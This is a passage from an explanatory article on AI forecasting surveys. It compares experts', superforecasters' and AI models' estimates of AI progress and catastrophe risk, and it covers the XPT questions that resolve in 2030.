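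In the same survey, FRI repeated a question from nine months earlier to track how individuals' answers had changed. The question used a ten-point scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The average expected level for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The gap between the groups roughly halved because the superforecasters' average rose more. Four months of argument during the XPT had produced no similar convergence on extinction. Nine months of news, with no organised debate, may have been more persuasive than the XPT's comment threads, though the question was also much less contentious.

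Both groups may still be underestimating progress. The evaluation group METR measures software tasks by how long they would take a human expert, and finds the longest that AI can complete with 80% reliability. In the spring of 2026, the median forecast for the end of that year was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3.4 hours among experts. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

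The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey in which experts expected AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, by the end of 2030. AI reached that score soon after the survey closed.

### Whether estimates of AI risk have changed

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about an AI catastrophe, using the XPT's threshold. It also asked for forecasts assuming slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall medians and forecasts by four leading AI models. The table compares these with the XPT's medians.

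| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Panel experts, assuming slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, assuming rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The panel's experts put the risk by 2100 at less than half the XPT experts' figure. Even when they assumed rapid progress, their estimate was slightly lower than the one the XPT's specialists gave without that assumption. Their median estimate for catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 10%, close to the XPT superforecasters' 9% and half the XPT experts' 20%.

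FRI surveyed different people for the panel, drawing on a wider range of professions than the XPT, where many experts had ties to effective altruism. This difference in recruitment seems a likelier explanation for the panel's lower estimate than experts becoming less afraid over those four years, since it would be odd for them to grow much calmer while AI was advancing faster than they had predicted. If so, the panel supports the suspicion that selection widened the XPT's original gap. A gap remains, because the panel's 5% is still more than twice the XPT superforecasters' 2.13%.

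The figures for 2030 also need to be compared with care, because the panel's forecasts cover about four and a half years and the XPT's cover about eight. Averaged over those periods, the panel experts' 0.3% is about 0.065% a year, which is about 50% higher than the XPT experts' 0.043%.

It is less clear whether the superforecasters' estimates have changed, because the Forecasting Research Institute's articles on the two spring surveys give no superforecaster median for an AI catastrophe. They do give one for a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%. Although the superforecasters accept that AI will be powerful soon, 70% of them expected its overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts. Neither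 answer shows whether their estimate of a catastrophe has risen.

The AI models' estimates resemble those of the XPT's AI experts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on other kinds. Critics raised the same doubt about the superforecasters. The models have also probably encountered the XPT's results in their training data, so their agreement with its experts does not independently confirm the experts' estimates. The models also did not agree closely with one another, and their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

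In another recent survey, a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes within five years. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* explains that "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, whereas the XPT's threshold was more than 800 million deaths. The survey's results look much more alarming only because it counts smaller harms, so they don't show that experts have become more worried.

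### The questions due in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute lists these among them:

- **AI and the economy:** whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists, when the first publicly known advanced AI appears, how much the United States spends on computer research, what share of its output comes from software and information services, and how many people in developed countries are in the labour force.
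- **Climate:** the global surface temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, and the share of electricity from solar and wind.
- **Global risks:** how many international health emergencies have killed at least 10,000 people, and whether nuclear weapons have caused significant casualties.

Bostrom's answer could separate the two groups most clearly. The experts gave a 9% chance that he would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.1 to 1, because both groups thought a no was more likely. The question also depends on one man's opinion, so even an AI that transformed the economy might not settle it.

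The absence of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would provide almost no evidence about which group is right. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the experts 99.65%, a ratio of 1.003 to 1. The number of health emergencies will not separate the groups either, since both predicted about two. FRI also plans to check whether the people who forecast best over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk from everyone else. That comparison can use each participant's whole record instead of a single event.
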